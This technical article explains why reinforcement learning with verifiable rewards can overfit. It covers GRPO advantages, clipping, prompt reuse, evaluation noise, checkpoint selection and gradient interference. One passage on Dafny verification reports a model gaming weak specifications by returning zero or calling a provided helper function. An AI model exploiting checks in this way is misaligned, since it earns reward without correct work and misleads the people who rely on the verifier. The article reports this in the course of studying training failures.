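# Overfitting in reasoning reinforcement learning: training reward that rises while held-out accuracy falls

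## Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models to reason by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as an arithmetic question with a known result or a programming exercise with tests. The method then makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Developers use RLVR late in training, after the model has learned from a large amount of text. They normally choose the problems before the run begins, and many runs go through them several times. The model can then overfit, meaning that further training improves its results on those problems but worsens its results on problems it never trained on.

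The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. The check depends on the subject. For *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model family, the mathematics checker cleans up the model's answer and uses algebra software to compare it with a reference answer, while the programming checker runs the code against test cases. Because the mathematics check covers only the answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

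### One training step

A prompt is one training problem as given to the model, and a rollout is one complete response that the model samples for it. A training step might draw 128 prompts from the set and sample a group of eight rollouts for each, for a total of 1,024. The model writes a rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. Rollouts for the same prompt therefore differ in wording, often in method, and sometimes in the final answer.

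Generating the rollouts takes the large majority of a step's time, according to Verma (2026) in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, because the model produces text one token at a time. During generation, the system records the probability of each token the model chose. The checker then scores the responses, which usually takes little time. A short calculation converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for its prompt. The update then changes the model's weights to make tokens more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable in rollouts with a negative one. The updated model generates the rollouts for the next step.

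When a prompt repeats in RLVR, the updated model writes new responses to it, and only the problem and its reference answer stay the same. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, the model sees the same target text on every pass.

### The GRPO advantage

The usual way to compute advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group instead. For a group with rewards r, the advantage of rollout i is

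Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, and every token in the rollout receives the same value.

If seven of eight rollouts are correct (reward 1) and one is wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.875. The squared deviations from the mean average about 0.109, so the standard deviation is about 0.331. The failure's advantage is (0 − 0.875) / 0.331, or about −2.65, and each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.875) / 0.331, or about +0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, and the failure has seven times the weight of any one success. If one rollout is correct and seven are wrong, the signs flip, and the correct one has an advantage of about +2.65.

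These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. The sample version divides by seven and gives −2.47 and +0.35. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which it uses, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. It also sets a small minimum for the denominator, because the standard deviation is zero when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. Every advantage in such a group is also zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

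Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. In an evenly split group the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing doubles the raw differences; in the seven-to-one group it triples them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives extra weight to questions where nearly all answers agree. *Olmo 3* treats the extra weight as a bias and omits the division. Without it, the two advantages in the example would be −0.875 and +0.125.

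### Limits on how far the model moves

GRPO inherits a safeguard from PPO called clipping. For each token, the update computes the ratio of the new probability to the one recorded when the model generated the token. Once this ratio has left a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

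*DAPO* linked this to a loss of variety in its first runs. The standard measure of variety is policy entropy, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. At one position it equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the tokens, and researchers average it over many positions. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. In those runs, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical, which left little to compare within a group. Raising the upper edge of the band from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher.

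Clipping restrains the model only relative to the version that wrote the current batch, so small changes can add up to a large one over hundreds of batches. To discourage this, the KL penalty subtracts from the training objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average, over text that the current model writes, of the logarithm of the current probability divided by the reference probability. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied it by 0.04.

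Many later recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* reports that removing the penalty did not destabilize training or lead to over-optimization. However, its model was trained on roughly 100,000 prompts from four domains, so the result is weak evidence about a run that cycles through a few hundred.

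### Three kinds of repetition

An RLVR run repeats itself in several ways, and papers use the word "epoch" for two of them.

Each time a run visits a problem, the model generates several rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem and *DAPO* used 16. More rollouts give a better estimate of the average score, but they still count as one visit.

After generation, the system may make several optimizer updates on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, while *DAPO* made sixteen by splitting 8,192 rollouts into portions of 512, so each rollout was used in one update. Other systems train on the same rollouts more than once, and each pass is called an epoch or "inner epoch". The recorded probabilities and the clipping exist largely to make repeated updates safe, because by the later updates the model has changed slightly since it generated the rollouts.

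For overfitting, the relevant kind of epoch is one pass over the whole set of prompts, with new rollouts each time. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which uses a form of PPO to train models to use a search tool, gives all the counts for one run. Each step drew 256 prompts and sampled five rollouts for each. The run then made four passes, or inner epochs, over those 1,280 rollouts in batches of 64, for 80 updates per step. After 500 steps it had made 40,000 updates but had drawn only 128,000 of its 170,000 prompts, which is three quarters of one epoch. The "4 epochs" in the settings therefore means that each rollout was used four times, while no problem was drawn more than once.

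*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reuses prompts of medium difficulty but has the current model answer them again instead of reusing old responses. Baroian and Berger impose a waiting period and a maximum number of reuses because they saw a risk of overfitting in returning to the same prompts too often.

The average number of visits to each prompt is easy to work out:

visits per prompt = (training steps × prompts per batch) / number of prompts

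In an invented example, a run of 600 steps draws 100 prompts per step from a set of 2,000. That makes 60,000 draws, or 30 visits per prompt, and with eight rollouts per visit the model attempts each problem 240 times. The same run on a set of 60,000 prompts would visit each one once. Both runs have 600 steps, so the step count alone does not show how much a run repeats its prompts. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, call the number of visits per prompt the reuse factor and vary it while holding total training volume constant.

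The batch size in this calculation must count prompts, but published batch sizes sometimes count rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* lists a training batch size of 1,024 and 64 outputs per question, so each step covered either 1,024 questions or 16, depending on what the 1,024 counts. The formula also underestimates how quickly *DAPO* goes through its prompts, because *DAPO* discards groups whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Its updates therefore come from problems that the model solves in some attempts but not others.

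### Measuring progress

Training reward is the average reward of rollouts on the training prompts, so it does not measure whether what a model has learned carries over to other problems. Researchers measure that on problems held out of training. In the standard setup, they use a validation set during the run to choose settings and decide when to stop, and a separate test set only at the end. They need the test set because, when they pick the best of many checkpoints by validation score, that score overstates how well the model does on new problems.

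RLVR papers do not always keep to this. *DAPO* charts accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, throughout training and reports its final result on the same problems. Tan and colleagues held out 500 problems from the same source as their training data and also tested on separate benchmarks. Problems from the same source give a cleaner test of overfitting, because a low score on a separate benchmark may only mean that the benchmark is harder than the training set. Both kinds of test problem must be absent from the training data. The *Olmo 3* team searched their data for eight-token sequences that also occurred in their evaluation sets, and removed training examples that matched at least half of the sequences in a test problem.

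The most common score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. If the reward is one for a correct response and zero otherwise, training reward estimates pass@1 on the training prompts. Because responses are sampled randomly, one attempt per problem gives a noisy estimate, so *DAPO* averages 32 runs over the AIME problems.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, write it as

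pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem one time in eight has a pass@8 of about 0.66 on it and a pass@256 of nearly 1. Benchmarks average pass@k over problems, so two models with equal pass@1 can differ greatly at higher k. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, as does a model that solves every problem half the time. At k = 8, the first model still scores 0.5, while the second scores above 0.99.

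### Why the same problems come back

Developers repeat problems because suitable ones are scarce, partly because the answers have to be checked. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) describes how builders of RLVR datasets typically discard mathematical proofs and open-ended medical reasoning, which a simple program cannot grade. Short answers still have to be verified, and *DE-Venus* (2026) identifies the cost of verified answers as a basic bottleneck. *DAPO* gathered competition problems from the web, then used a language model to rewrite questions so that the answers became whole numbers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The resulting dataset had about 17,000 prompts.

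A checkable problem must also be of the right difficulty. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from open collections and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. Only 12.2% produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the rest every time. These shares depend on the model and the limit on response length. On a harder subset, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the proportion of problems it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. Training also leaves fewer problems with mixed results. In the *Golden Goose* experiments, one small model had already been through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and only about a quarter of its 136,000 training problems still gave mixed results. Both papers promote methods for generating new problems, which is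 an incentive to stress the shortage, but these figures are simple counts.

For gpt-oss-120b, 12.2% of the pool is about 9,500 usable problems. At *DAPO*'s rate of 512 prompts per step, a run would go through all of them in 19 steps. The larger *Olmo 3* model trained for 750 steps. Its developers then extended the run to 2,300 steps and stopped for lack of computing power, while performance was still rising.

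## What counts as overfitting, and runs that show it

The generalization gap is a model's performance on its training prompts minus its performance on held-out prompts from the same distribution, scored the same way. Most trained models have a gap, and it does no harm on its own. RLVR papers use "overfitting" for three patterns: training reward and held-out accuracy both rise, but training reward stays ahead; held-out accuracy levels off while training reward keeps climbing; or held-out accuracy falls while training reward climbs. Only the third is overfitting in the strict sense, because only then would an earlier checkpoint have been the better model. Training through a plateau wastes computing power but doesn't change held-out accuracy.

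*PIPer* (2025) trains a model to write scripts that set up software projects, and it shows the harmless case. Reward rose on both training and validation tasks and then slowed or levelled off, with a small gap between the two rewards.

The gap between training reward and held-out accuracy can also widen without held-out accuracy falling. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared standard GRPO with a modified version on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Every ten steps, the modified version kept only the strongest component of the accumulated change in each weight matrix. Standard GRPO earned clearly higher training reward, but the two versions scored nearly the same on the test set. Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting". The extra reward evidently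 did not carry over to new puzzles, but standard GRPO did not get worse at them, so this does not count as overfitting under the strict definition.

### A plateau: twenty epochs on MATH

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, on the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. Each step used 1,024 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so an epoch took about seven steps and all 20 epochs took 140. By the end, the model had attempted each problem about 150 times.

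For the first five epochs, training success and accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set, rose together. Training success then rose from 68.69% to 77.06% by epoch 20, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%. Over the whole run, the share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Late training was therefore spent mostly on problems the model already solved almost every time.

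At epoch 5, the model apparently did worse on its training problems than on new ones, which shows that the size of the gap between training and test scores can mean little on its own. One set of problems may be easier, and training rollouts often use different sampling settings from test responses. In this run, the length limit was 3,072 tokens in training and 4,096 in the final tests. The change in the gap is more informative, and the gap grew by about eight points in 15 epochs.

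In another run from the same study, accuracy kept rising. This run used a variant that gives correct rollouts only 0.3 times their usual weight. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 74.0% at epoch 5 to 75.6% at epoch 10 and 76.5% at epoch 20, and its accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose by two to three points between epochs 5 and 20. The study trained each method only once, so it is hard to tell whether the weighting caused the difference.

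### Overtraining and pass@256

The two harder benchmarks are OlympiadBench, with 675 competition problems, and MinervaMath, with 272 undergraduate questions in mathematics and science. Averaged over both, the untrained model scored about 26% on pass@1 and 80% on pass@256. The standard run scored 37.3% and 75.2% at epoch 5, then 37.7% and 70.6% at epoch 20. Nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first quarter of the run, while pass@256 fell both before and after epoch 5.

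Chen and colleagues explain this by what they call overtraining. An update is overtraining, relative to a chosen metric, when it goes to a problem whose contribution to that metric is already close to its maximum. Such an update can hardly raise the metric, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already favors. How soon this point comes depends on the metric. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

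k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The rate at which pass@1 rises with p, the probability that a single rollout succeeds, is always 1. For pass@256, the rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. One success in eight rollouts gives an estimated p of 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. By this measure, only problems on which all eight rollouts failed can still raise pass@256, and most of an ordinary run is overtraining.

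The estimate is crude because one success in eight attempts is weak evidence that p is 1/8. A problem with a p of 0.003 will produce at least one success in eight attempts about 2% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 0.54. Chen and colleagues also calculate the expected rate over all values of p, treating them as equally likely beforehand. This rate is 8.73 after eight failures and 0.27 after one success. Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, relies on this steep drop, but 0.27 is still far larger than 4 × 10⁻¹³.

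The drop in pass@256 itself looks real. On three held-out benchmarks, the untrained model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 epochs, the trained model failed all 256 attempts on 152 of them, and it solved only 38 of the 265 problems that the untrained model never solved. Some of these changes are luck, because a problem with one success before training can easily have none afterwards. But 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training. If the chance of solving a problem on each attempt had not changed, five successes across both sets of attempts would all fall in the earlier set only about 3% of the time.

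A rising training pass@1 and a falling held-out pass@256 do not show that the model overfitted, because they are different metrics. Held-out pass@256 should be compared with pass@256 on the training problems, which may also fall, because the model's answers become less varied there too. Losing variety on both sets is a problem, but it is not a generalization gap.

### A fall: program verification in Dafny

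Max Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), reports a held-out curve that turns down. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets a formal specification. The data had 618 training prompts and 265 validation prompts from the same collection. Each training step used 16 prompts with eight rollouts each, and every five steps the model answered each validation prompt once.

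Validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, about 13 epochs in. Over those last 70 steps, training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752, so the gap between training and validation reward widened from 0.013 to 0.212. Max Tan reads this as a sign of overfitting.

A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, so the mean reward can overstate the share of programs that verified. With a mean of 0.581, that share could be anywhere from 53.4%, if all the other programs compiled, to 58.1%, if none did. At the end of the run, the range is 48.8% to 53.9%. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the verified share could have held steady, but only if the share of programs that compiled changed drastically.

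Verification also did not guarantee a correct program. The specification for one task required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another task came with a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Max Tan found these cases among five validation prompts logged at each checkpoint, too few to estimate an overall rate. The validation tasks came from the same flawed collection as the training tasks, so such tricks could raise both the training and validation curves.

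Max Tan filtered out the weak specifications and ran the training again on 919 tasks. Held-out reward fell much more steeply this time, from a peak of 0.247 at step 120 to 0.097 by step 150. But training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. The model was getting worse at the problems it trained on, which is a different failure from overfitting. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar run with 321 training prompts and rewards based on grading rubrics. The average training score fell from 0.825 in epoch 3 to 0.698 in epoch 5, and the validation score fell from a peak of 0.795 to 0.629.

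### How large a fall has to be

The fall in the first Dafny run was 4.2 points, worth about 11 of the 265 validation problems. To judge whether chance could produce it, one needs the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions it might have contained. If a model gives one answer to each of n questions and gets a share p right, the standard error of that share is

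√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a model that gets half the questions right, this gives the following values in percentage points:

| Problems in the test | Value of one problem | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 265 | 0.4 | 3.1 | ±6.0 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |

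These margins are for a single score. If two models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times as large. Checkpoints of one run answer the same questions, so a hard set of questions lowers both scores and part of the error cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on shared questions and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about equal to that of one score. The last column therefore roughly gives the smallest fall that would be significant at the usual 5% level with one answer per question. The Dafny fall is smaller than its 6-point margin, and on a 30-problem test even a 15-point fall would not be significant. A test the size of MATH-500 could miss a real decline of two or three points, so a flat curve there does not rule out mild overfitting.

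Sampling more answers per question makes a score less noisy, up to a limit. Miller divides the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers, and more sampling shrinks only the second. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second part makes up two thirds of the variance with one answer per question. On 30 problems, unlimited sampling would then cut the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.3.

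Differences are easier to detect between checkpoints that share a starting point. Wang compared two training runs from the same initial checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The choice of tasks added about a sixth as much error to the measured difference between the runs as randomness in the answers did. Averaging each task's results over five neighboring checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Standard errors are still needed when a training curve looks smooth, because the curve uses the same questions at every step and so doesn't show the error from choosing them.

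Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points. It varied most on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds. On MATH-500 it averaged 84.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Five may be too few, because the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ.

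Those seeds affect only the answers of a finished model, and repeating the training adds another source of variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed scored up to 7.7 points apart. That figure comes from supervised training of one model in one configuration, so it is not an estimate for RLVR. Still, it makes conclusions from single runs look fragile, and both the MATH plateau and the Dafny fall come from single runs.

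### Picking the best checkpoint

A long run produces many checkpoints, and papers often report the best one. If developers choose it by its test score, that score is inflated, just as a validation score would be if they chose by validation, because the top checkpoint is likely to be lucky as well as good. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be, on average, 3.7 points above the true value. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They studied searches for the best prompt, but the same statistics apply to checkpoints.

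Verma ran into it while training a model to answer questions with a search tool. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, when tested on about 36 questions from each. With 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. There was also a problem beyond sampling error, since two evaluations of the same model, both with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1% overall. Verma did not resolve the discrepancy.

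*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures how the rule for selecting checkpoints affects scores across 24 sets of RLVR results. Taking the checkpoint with the best overall score gave results about 1.7 to 2 points higher than stopping every run in a group at the same point. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark added another half point. Some of that difference is probably real, since a run's best checkpoint may actually be better than one at an arbitrary step.

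Selection may also explain some of what Hochlehnert and colleagues call overfitting. LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model. On AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, slightly below the base model's 8.7%. Developers who repeatedly chose settings and checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores could produce this pattern even if held-out accuracy never fell during training.

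*AIPO* (2026) avoided the bias by evaluating every method on a validation set every ten steps and using those results, not the test sets, to choose checkpoints. In its 200-step runs, training and validation accuracy both stayed flat after roughly 100 to 120 steps.

Reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later decline, while measuring the decline from that checkpoint exaggerates it, because luck inflates the peak but not the final score. The Dafny run's peak was the highest of about a hundred validation scores, so its final score would probably have been lower even if the model had stopped changing. The change in training reward is also uncertain if the reported rewards come from single steps, since a different draw of 16 prompts could easily move the average by ten points. The run may well have overfitted, but its numbers are about as consistent with a plateau.

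## How repeated updates fit particular problems

Every prompt trains the same weights, so an update made for one problem also changes how the model answers others. Part of the change may help with many problems, for example by making the model check its arithmetic more often. Another part may help only with the problem that produced it, for example by making "42" a more likely answer to that question. Both parts raise training reward, but only the first raises held-out accuracy.

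### Shared and problem-specific learning

How far an update spreads depends on the gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction of weight change that raises its log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fastest. For a small step, the log-odds x of problem j change by approximately

Δxⱼ = η Σᵢ Pᵢ (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where η is the step size, Pᵢ is the push from prompt i's rollouts and gᵢ is its gradient. The product gᵢ · gⱼ is positive if the same weight changes help both problems, near zero if they have nothing in common, and negative if helping one hurts the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, apply this approximation to a model's verdicts on programs, but it works the same way for correct answers.

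Suppose the product is c for any two different problems and 1 + c for a problem with itself. If we leave out η, one pass over the training set raises the log-odds of a new problem by cS, where S is the sum of all the pushes. It raises the log-odds of training problem j by cS + Pⱼ, where the extra Pⱼ is specific to that problem.

If c = 0.01 and 1,000 prompts each push with strength 1, cS is 10. A new problem gains 10 per pass and a training problem gains 11, so nearly all the learning carries over to new problems. Once the model has mastered 980 prompts and only 20 still push, cS is 0.2. New problems then gain 0.2 per pass, while each of the 20 gains 1.2. A training set of ten prompts has a similar gap from the start, with gains of 0.1 on new problems and 1.1 on its own.

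These numbers are invented, and in a real model the products vary from pair to pair and change during training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) provides a partial check. It found that gradient similarity was 2.3 times as high for easy prompts as for prompts the model learned slowly, and 1.5 times as high after matching the number of correct rollouts. Slow prompts are the ones that still produce updates late in a run, so late updates probably carry over to other problems less than early ones do. The problem-specific part may then build up over many epochs, but this is inferred from the evidence above and was not measured directly.

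Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyzes how the speed of learning depends on the number of problems in label-free RLVR. This training has no reference answers, so the model answers each problem several times and the answers that agree with the majority earn the reward. In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has one parameter of its own and one that it shares with all the others. With N problems, a problem's own parameter changes at a rate proportional to 1/N, because most steps draw other problems. Every problem updates the shared parameter, so its rate doesn't depend on N.

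Without reference answers, the danger comes from learning that is shared across problems. If it drifts toward one answer, the majority votes shift with it and reinforce the drift, until the model gives the same answer to every problem. A larger training set slows problem-specific learning, so the drift has more time to grow before individual answers settle. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level for two possible answers. Ding set out to explain the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that label-free training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and consistently failed on 512 or more.

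With reference answers, the effect of set size should reverse, because the part of the updates that problems share then consists largely of skills that help on all of them. For the same number of steps, a smaller set gives each problem more updates, so the model learns more that is specific to that problem. Ding did not test this case and used no pretrained language model. Ding's small neural network, which compared sums of digits, collapsed more often with more problems and never collapsed when its design cancelled the shared direction. But forecasts based on gradients measured before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always forecasting collapse.

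### How an update can hurt other problems

If c and the pushes are positive, held-out accuracy can level off and lag further behind training accuracy, but it can't fall. Overfitting in the strict sense, where held-out accuracy falls, requires updates that lower accuracy on other problems.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured harm of this kind. They trained two small code models to judge programs, with one reward for answering "correct" and another for reporting a bug with a working counterexample. On faulty programs, they varied the average reward for a bug report relative to the reward for answering "correct". The models still recognized correct programs about as well as before training when this ratio was two, but called about half of them buggy when it was three. Gradient products from before training had predicted a change near a ratio of 2.2, though each condition had only one run.

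*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports something similar in mathematics. When models trained only on hard problems, extra steps tended to lower average accuracy on MATH-500 because the models gradually lost the ability to solve easy problems. But pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the base model could not solve.

### Which prompts still give a signal

GRPO learns from a prompt only if its group contains both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

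1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For eight rollouts, this gives:

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups expected in 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 19.8 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 11.4 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The chance that a group is mixed is the same for success rates p and 1 − p, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time gives a signal as rarely as one it solves 99% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the useful range because at least 80% of groups are mixed at those rates.

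When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lopsided group of rollouts counts as much as an evenly split one. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that the squared advantages in any group with both correct and incorrect rollouts add up to the same total, which for eight rollouts is 8 with the population standard deviation and 7 with the sample version. Without this division, a group of eight with a single failure has less than half the weight of an evenly split one.

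Getting a training signal from more groups does not guarantee that a model learns more. Sha and colleagues estimated each prompt's difficulty in advance, which cut the share of groups without a signal by 55% in the first ten steps, compared with the same selection method without those estimates. Over sixteen runs with the estimates and sixteen without, MATH-500 accuracy differed by only 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

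As training goes on, a growing share of the mixed groups comes from prompts that the model still fails, some of which have wrong reference answers. For example, if 100 of 10,000 prompts are mislabelled and the model gives the wrong reference answer in 10% of its attempts at those, about 57 of the 100 produce a mixed group on each pass. While the model solves the other 9,900 problems half the time, the mislabelled prompts supply 0.6% of all mixed groups. When its success rate on those other problems reaches 99%, they supply 7%, and at 99.9% they supply 42%. In plain GRPO the total number of mixed groups shrinks as the success rate rises, but *DAPO* refills each batch with mixed groups, so the mislabelled prompts take up a growing share of full-sized updates.

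The updates on these prompts are also strong. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), if n₊ rollouts in a group earn the reward and n₋ do not, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √(n₋/n₊). For one success in eight, that is 2.65, even if the success was luck. On a mislabelled prompt, the update reinforces a wrong answer and may suppress correct ones among the other seven rollouts. Each rewarded rollout makes another more likely. As the success rate rises from 1% toward 50%, the chance that a group of eight has mixed rewards, and so provides a training signal, rises from 8% to 99%. Sound reasoning rarely leads to the wrong answer, so most of what the model learns here is probably either specific to the prompt or harmful elsewhere. This makes experiments with deliberately wrong labels a useful test of memorization.

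If the labels are good, the loss of signal slows further learning. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which already scored 82.5% on MATH, on the MATH training set. GRPO raised that score to 86.4%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stalled at around 25%. When half of the rollouts were sampled uniformly from several likely tokens at each position, which made the groups more varied, training on the same problems brought AIME 2025 accuracy to 41.7%. Lack of signal therefore seems to explain the plateau better than problem-specific learning does.

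Training may repair damage to its own problems better than damage to held-out ones. Suppose an update on a hard prompt lowers the success rate on an easy one from 99% to 90%. The chance that the easy prompt's next group gives a signal rises from 8% to 57%, so training can repair the damage. An equally easy held-out problem benefits only if the repair carries over. Training reward could then keep rising while held-out accuracy slowly falls. This is conjecture, but it fits the forgetting reported in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, where the training set had no easy prompts to trigger repairs.

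### One bit per rollout

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, which it does when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 90% it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% only 0.08, or 0.65 for a group of eight attempts. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a written solution, supplies far more. A 500-token solution carries about 160 bits on the first pass if the model gives each token a probability of 0.8.

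RLVR should therefore memorize more slowly. Ye and colleagues cite a related result from the company Thinking Machines on LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even with very small add-ons, as expected if the model has little information to store.

Sampling fresh responses should also slow memorization, since the model doesn't train on a fixed text. The checker can reward an answer only after the model produces it, so if the model would give the reference answer once in a million attempts, no practical number of epochs will teach it that answer. In supervised training, the training text contains the answer from the first pass.

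Neither argument rules out memorization. A whole number below 1,000 takes only about ten bits to store, and in the 20-epoch MATH run the model attempted each problem about 150 times. Varied wording does not fully prevent memorization either, because the correct rollouts for a prompt all share the same final answer. Training therefore reinforces that answer most consistently, and the answer is what a memorizing model would store.

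### Concentration on a few solution paths

The rollouts are also less varied than one might expect from fresh sampling, because they come from the model being trained. In a simplified setting where each method of solving a problem has its own adjustable score, the average update raises a correct method's score in proportion to how often the model uses that method. If one correct method appears in 40% of rollouts and another in 20%, the first method's score rises twice as much on average. The first method then appears even more often and its lead grows, although both methods earn the same reward.

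d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this on tasks with several valid solutions, such as graph coloring, where a program can tell which solution a response used. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for eight epochs on 384 problems of each of five kinds, using three algorithms. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct responses to the same held-out problem were less likely to differ after training than before. On Python tasks, the model could solve 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. Since the effect appears on held-out problems, much of the concentration is shared learning, and it often came with equal or better accuracy.

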